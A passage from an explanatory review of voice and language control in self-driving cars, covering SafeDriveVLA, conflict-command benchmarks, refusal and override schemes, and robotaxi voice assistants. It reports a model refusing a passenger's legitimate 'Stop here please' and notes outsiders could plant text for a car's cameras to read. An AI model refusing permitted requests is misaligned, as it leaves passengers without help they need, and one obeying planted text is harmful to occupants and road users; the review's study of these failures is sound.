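That rule should not apply to "stop", since stopping late is usually better than not stopping. A request to stop arguably shouldn't depend on a language model. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo run, the model's output for "Stop here please" was "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The keyword rules selected the stop action. However, keyword matching could also be triggered by "don't stop here", and an unnecessary stop in a traffic lane can be dangerous.

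### A safety argument with missing evidence

Feakins and colleagues put their results into a safety argument, which breaks a large claim about safety into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Their argument addresses one hazard, steering too late, and two possible causes. The first cause, delay, falls under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise when nothing in the car has broken. The second is a model whose behaviour departs from human values or from what people intend the system to do. ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, covers this as value alignment, but only in a few short sections.

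To support the claim about values, a carmaker would have to show that it had chosen a suitable model, tested it in the car's own setting and added safeguards. The researchers found all three parts incomplete. Methods for choosing a model based on its values are largely untested, the models kept choosing doubtful scripts, and it is unclear how a monitor would recognise a bad choice during a drive. The claim about delay failed on the measurements above. A carmaker that buys a closed model is in a particularly weak position because it controls neither the training data nor the training, so it has to build its case mostly from tests of the finished product.

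The paper treats the refusal to stop as a failure of value alignment. It happened once in 120 trials, with the oldest of the four models, and is weak evidence about current ones. But a safety argument also has to cover rare failures, and 30 commands per model are far too few to rule them out.

### Requests the road does not allow

A passenger may ask for a right turn where there is no road, or for a parking bay that is already occupied. Maps, lane markings and object detection can reveal most such cases. But because the great majority of requests are reasonable, even a fairly accurate check will reject more reasonable requests than impossible ones.

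Suppose that ten of 1,000 requests are impossible, and a check rejects nine of them but also rejects 10 per cent of the 990 feasible ones. Then 99 of its 108 rejections, more than nine in ten, would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but iMotion-LLM, described earlier, did reject many feasible requests.

Checks for illegal actions have a similar weakness. A speed limit on a map is easy to enforce, but the map may be out of date. A rule against crossing a solid line could leave the car stuck behind a broken-down van. Unsafe requests are even harder to check for, because a request that is safe on one road can be dangerous on another.

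### SafeDriveVLA

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, published in October 2026, deal with this last kind of conflict. They give the example "increase the speed to 15 m/s", which is harmless on an open highway but not when a pedestrian is crossing. Their driving model decides whether to follow an instruction before it plans a path:

1. Software matches the words of the instruction to one of six manoeuvres, such as a left turn or a lane change to the right.
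2. It looks up the average path for that manoeuvre in the training data, covering 2.5 seconds.
3. A world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, estimates what would follow if the car took that path immediately.
4. The driving model combines this prediction with the camera image and the instruction, and chooses one of three modes: "strict" (carry out the instruction now), "cautious" (follow it while giving way to hazards) or "fallback" (override it).
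5. It then generates a path to suit the chosen mode.

In symbols, with $x$ for the camera image, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat z$ for the imagined future, $m$ for the mode and $a$ for the path,

$$p(m,a\mid x,\ell,\hat z)=p(m\mid x,\ell,\hat z)\;p(a\mid m,x,\ell,\hat z)$$

The separate factor for $m$ lets the developers train the decision directly. Without it, a recording of a car that waits before changing lanes would teach the model only that "change lanes" sometimes goes with driving straight.

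However, the mode labels are crude. Rules assign them based on what the expert driving program did over the next 2.5 seconds, and a car that stands still throughout is labelled "fallback". A car waiting in a queue therefore gets the same label as one that overrides a dangerous request. In a sample of 3,225 training moments, 44 per cent had this label.

The imagined futures contain some useful information about danger. Xie and colleagues tested this on clips that began without a hazard, scoring detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two seconds ahead, the score was 0.74 with the imagined future, 0.65 with only the first moment of the clip and 0.79 with the real future.

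### Three hundred conflict scenes

A test of how existing models handle unsafe commands used 300 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, replacing the original command in each with a left or right turn. Obeying would take the car off the drivable road or into the oncoming lane in 174 scenes, and would cause a collision in the other 126. The table gives the NAVSIM driving scores.

| Model | Original command | Conflicting command |
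|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 88.2 | 70.7 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 76.9 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.5 | 81.7 |
| CuriousVLA | 90.6 | 84.4 |

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, random commands barely changed another model's NAVSIM score. Here the researchers chose commands that are dangerous to obey, so the lower scores are evidence that the commands affect these models. But a model that ignored every command would lose no points and would appear to have the best judgement.

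Xie and colleagues therefore paired their conflict tests with an obedience test on 210 simulated routes. These routes have no other traffic and only green lights, so the car should carry out every instruction. They didn't run SafeDriveVLA on the 300 NAVSIM scenes, because it was trained in the CARLA simulator with a single camera. Instead, they ran it on the obedience test and on 150 simulated routes where an unsafe instruction arrives at a dangerous moment.

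| Model | Safe instructions followed | Driving score, unsafe instructions | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 72.8 | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, set to follow instructions | 55.6% | 56.3 | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, set to put safety first | 55.6% | 72.8 | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or imagined futures | 55.1% | 79.2 | 46 | 47 |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 59.8% | 87.3 | 40 | 10 |
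| Full SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 85.9 | 38 | 9 |

The modes account for most of the drop in traffic violations. They made the car generally more cautious, and it still followed only 60 per cent of safe instructions. Adding the imagined futures raised that to 83 per cent with almost no loss of safety, apparently because the model could then identify when obeying was harmless. Lane changes improved most. SimLingo completed none in this test, while the full system completed 64 per cent of left lane changes and 72 per cent of right ones.

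The paper highlights the fall in collisions from 60 to 38, but the version without either new component had 46, so nearly two thirds of the improvement came from other differences between the models. Even 38 collisions is a lot for 150 routes.

SafeDriveVLA also follows speed requests poorly. It missed the requested speed by 4.28 metres per second on average, or about 15 kilometres an hour, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 metres per second for SimLingo. The six stored paths don't include speed, so the world model predicts the same future for "drive at 15 m/s" as for "drive at 5 m/s". Some of the unsafe instructions concern speed, so a model that follows speed requests poorly will look safer on those instructions. The percentage of safe instructions followed doesn't correct for this, because it leaves speed out.

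A smaller test used 15 routes with instructions that would be dangerous anywhere. These instructions lowered SimLingo's driving score from 95.7 to 76.0 and SafeDriveVLA's from 94.7 to 83.9. Outsiders could have a similar effect by placing text where a car's cameras or software will read it, so a system also needs to check whether an instruction came from its passenger.

Xie and colleagues caution that the imagined futures can be wrong and do not formally guarantee safety. The six manoeuvres also leave out most of what passengers might ask for, such as "Park behind the white van".

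### Ask, refuse, offer an alternative or block

SafeDriveVLA overrides dangerous instructions but has no step for telling the passenger. *Cartender*'s gate, which weakens instructions that don't suit the scene, doesn't tell the passenger either. The passenger may think the car misheard and repeat the request more forcefully. A car has better options, shown here for a passenger who says "stop here" on a blind bend.

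| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Are you unwell, or do you want to get out?" | The answer may come too late |
| Refuse | "I can't stop safely on this bend." | The passenger still needs to stop |
| Offer an alternative | "There's a lay-by in 300 metres. I'll stop there." | It may not meet the need |
| Block outside the model | The doors stay shut until the car has stopped | It allows no exceptions |

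Asking the passenger what they mean is best when the car is unsure and can keep driving safely in the meantime, but it is pointless if every answer leads to the same action. On the bend, the car should head for the lay-by whether the passenger is ill or wants to get out, so it can ask on the way.

Offering an alternative is usually more useful than just refusing, but to find one, the car has to work out what the request was for. Current driving models are poor at this, as their responses to the few unsafe requests in Language2Drive showed.

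Blocking outside the model means that ordinary software prevents an action whatever the language model decides. One example is *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated city where language models drive cars and other language models play the passengers. Fixed rules stop the driving model from opening a door or the boot while the car is moving, and from playing video during a drive. Under a separate guide, the driving model should refuse, announce the reason and suggest a safe alternative, such as stopping before opening the door or playing music instead of the video.

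A passenger's phrasing can't change such a rule's decision, and developers can test the rule completely because it depends only on the car's speed. It can still give a false alarm if the speed sensor is wrong, or if passengers need to escape from a car that is still rolling. More importantly, few driving decisions are this simple. "Overtake only when it is safe", for example, can't be reduced to one number. The VehicleArena simulator leaves that decision to the driving model, but records traffic violations and deducts points for them.

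The benchmark provides little evidence of how well models refuse. Nine models each attempted 112 tasks, and the driving model opened the guide to refusals in only 18 of the 1,008 combinations of model and task. The grading rules for passenger requests also have no provision for refusals on safety grounds, although they give credit for an honest refusal when the car lacks the necessary equipment.

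VehicleArena describes a milder conflict, in which a safe request defeats the purpose of the trip. Simulated passengers often asked the car to slow down, for instance to 20 kilometres an hour in fog. Without the passenger, one model arrived before the deadline in 59.8 per cent of trips instead of 48.2, and another in 63.4 per cent instead of 50.0. In about four in ten of the trips that succeeded only without a passenger, the car with a passenger had obeyed a request to drive slowly and run out of time. The car could tell the passenger that driving slowly will make them late and let them choose, which is better than obeying silently or refusing.

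### When a machine should disobey

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys is neither safe nor very useful. In their scheme, a machine should check whether a request is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a law or moral norm, and finally whether it would disrupt something more important. To save time, the machine should run these checks only when a request raises concern. It must explain any refusal, which the user may overrule in some cases.

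| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| Impossible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for others | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The case for allowing an override is that machines make mistakes and exist to carry out people's wishes. Adults may also risk their own safety, but not a cyclist's. In one of the paper's examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn that would get its passenger to a hospital sooner, and the passenger forces it to turn. In another, the passenger wants the same U-turn just to save time, and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras.

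A passenger can overrule a refusal to break the law but not a refusal to endanger others. Most traffic laws exist to protect others, so the two rules could conflict, but checking safety first prevents much of the conflict. A U-turn into oncoming traffic would fail the safety check, and the passenger could not override that. The law would be the remaining objection only if the street were really empty. This relies on the car to judge whether the street is empty, and a passenger in a hurry has an incentive to dispute that judgement if the car decides there is traffic.

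The paper is not quite consistent about whether users can override a refusal when the risk is to themselves. The table allows it, but the discussion of a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner in front of a car running a red light rules it out when the harm could be serious. A possible compromise is to allow overrides only for risks that the user understands. A blind pedestrian can't judge the risk from a car they can't see, and a passenger looking at a phone is in much the same position.

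Slavkovik and colleagues also require that a person who overrules the machine understands what will go wrong and accepts liability for it. A surgeon working with a medical robot might meet those conditions, but a taxi passenger may be drunk, frightened or 12 years old, doesn't own the car and probably can't judge the risk in the few seconds available. Their position paper includes no working system to show how a conversation about overruling the machine would go.

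### The harm done by stopping

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that refusing a request can be less cautious than it seems, even if the car then stops. When a self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, it normally enters a "minimal risk condition", which means slowing down, pulling over if possible and stopping. This lowers the risk of a collision, but it relies on everyone else being able to work around a stationary car.

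Tandon and colleagues collected 11 reports of such failures. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In 2026, a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance crew heading to a fatal shooting in Austin. In other cases, police officers on the scene could not get a stopped car to move without going through the company's remote staff. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to understand human gestures and speech, because people at the scene often know what the car should do.

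The reports are good evidence that cars cause harm when they can't take guidance. They are weaker evidence that cars should obey passengers, because the people who needed to direct the cars were mostly police officers and emergency crews with legal authority over traffic. Some of the failures involved driving rather than stopping. One car drove away from police during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes. The sample is also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and one report concerns a delivery robot.

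The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tandon and colleagues also want a car to check whether "pull over here" is feasible, lawful and safe before complying, and Slavkovik and colleagues want people to be able to overrule a mistaken refusal. It is still an open question whose instruction should count and what the car should do when it is unsure. A passenger who tells a stalled robotaxi to move forward so that an ambulance can pass may be right, but the car would have to check for itself that the way is clear.

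One robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote staff advise a car when it signals for help but don't steer it. Such staff could also judge a disputed request from a passenger, if enough of them are available. When many cars get stuck at once, as in North Beach, passengers might wait a long time.

### What passengers can ask for today

Robotaxi passengers have very little spoken control over the driving. In July, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini for the company's new Ojai vehicles. Passengers can use it to set the air conditioning, ask about the trip or ask the car to pull over. Apart from that last request, the assistant cannot control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to live driving data. In August, Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) described the assistant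 as entirely independent of the driving system.

Like VehicleArena's, this block sits outside the model, but it operates on a much larger scale. If Gemini misunderstands "go faster", the car's driving doesn't change. However, Gemini also can't make the ride gentler when a passenger says "I feel sick", or use live data to explain why the car has just braked. Waymo chose these limits early. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that instructions for a pre-release version already ruled out changing the route or controlling the windows and seats.

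Tesla gives its assistant, Grok, more influence over where the car goes. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) described a December 2025 update that let drivers add, remove and reorder destinations by speaking. If the driver has switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the car then drives the new route. Electrek (2026) reported in July that Grok had since gained control of phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver still has to use a scroll wheel, a stalk or the screen to start the driving system, and also has to press the brake pedal to confirm if the car is parked.

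Tesla was developing spoken control of its cars' driving in the summer of 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026) that a Tesla owner had asked to be able to direct the car as one would a human driver, for instance by pointing out which driveway to use. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied, "Working on it." In June, Elon Musk had estimated that the feature would arrive in about three months. If the car mishears "turn left at the stop sign", a supervising driver can correct it, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi cannot.

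Other carmakers are equipping production cars with models that can process language. Xie and colleagues report that Li Auto has deployed its vision-language-action model in customers' cars and that NVIDIA is bringing Alpamayo to the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Even if a model can take text as input, passengers may not be able to give it instructions, because the manufacturer decides which inputs to connect.

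None of the incidents that Tandon and colleagues list began with a passenger's spoken request, but so few cars act on speech that this is not evidence that the practice is safe. The standards also offer little guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 has short passages on value alignment, and the draft IEEE P3474 proposes scenarios and measurements for judging whether an automated car behaves as people expect.

Waymo's announcement doesn't cover who would be liable if a requested pullover led to a collision. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a person take on liability by overruling the machine, but that fits this case badly because the passenger hasn't overruled anything and the car still chooses where and how to stop.
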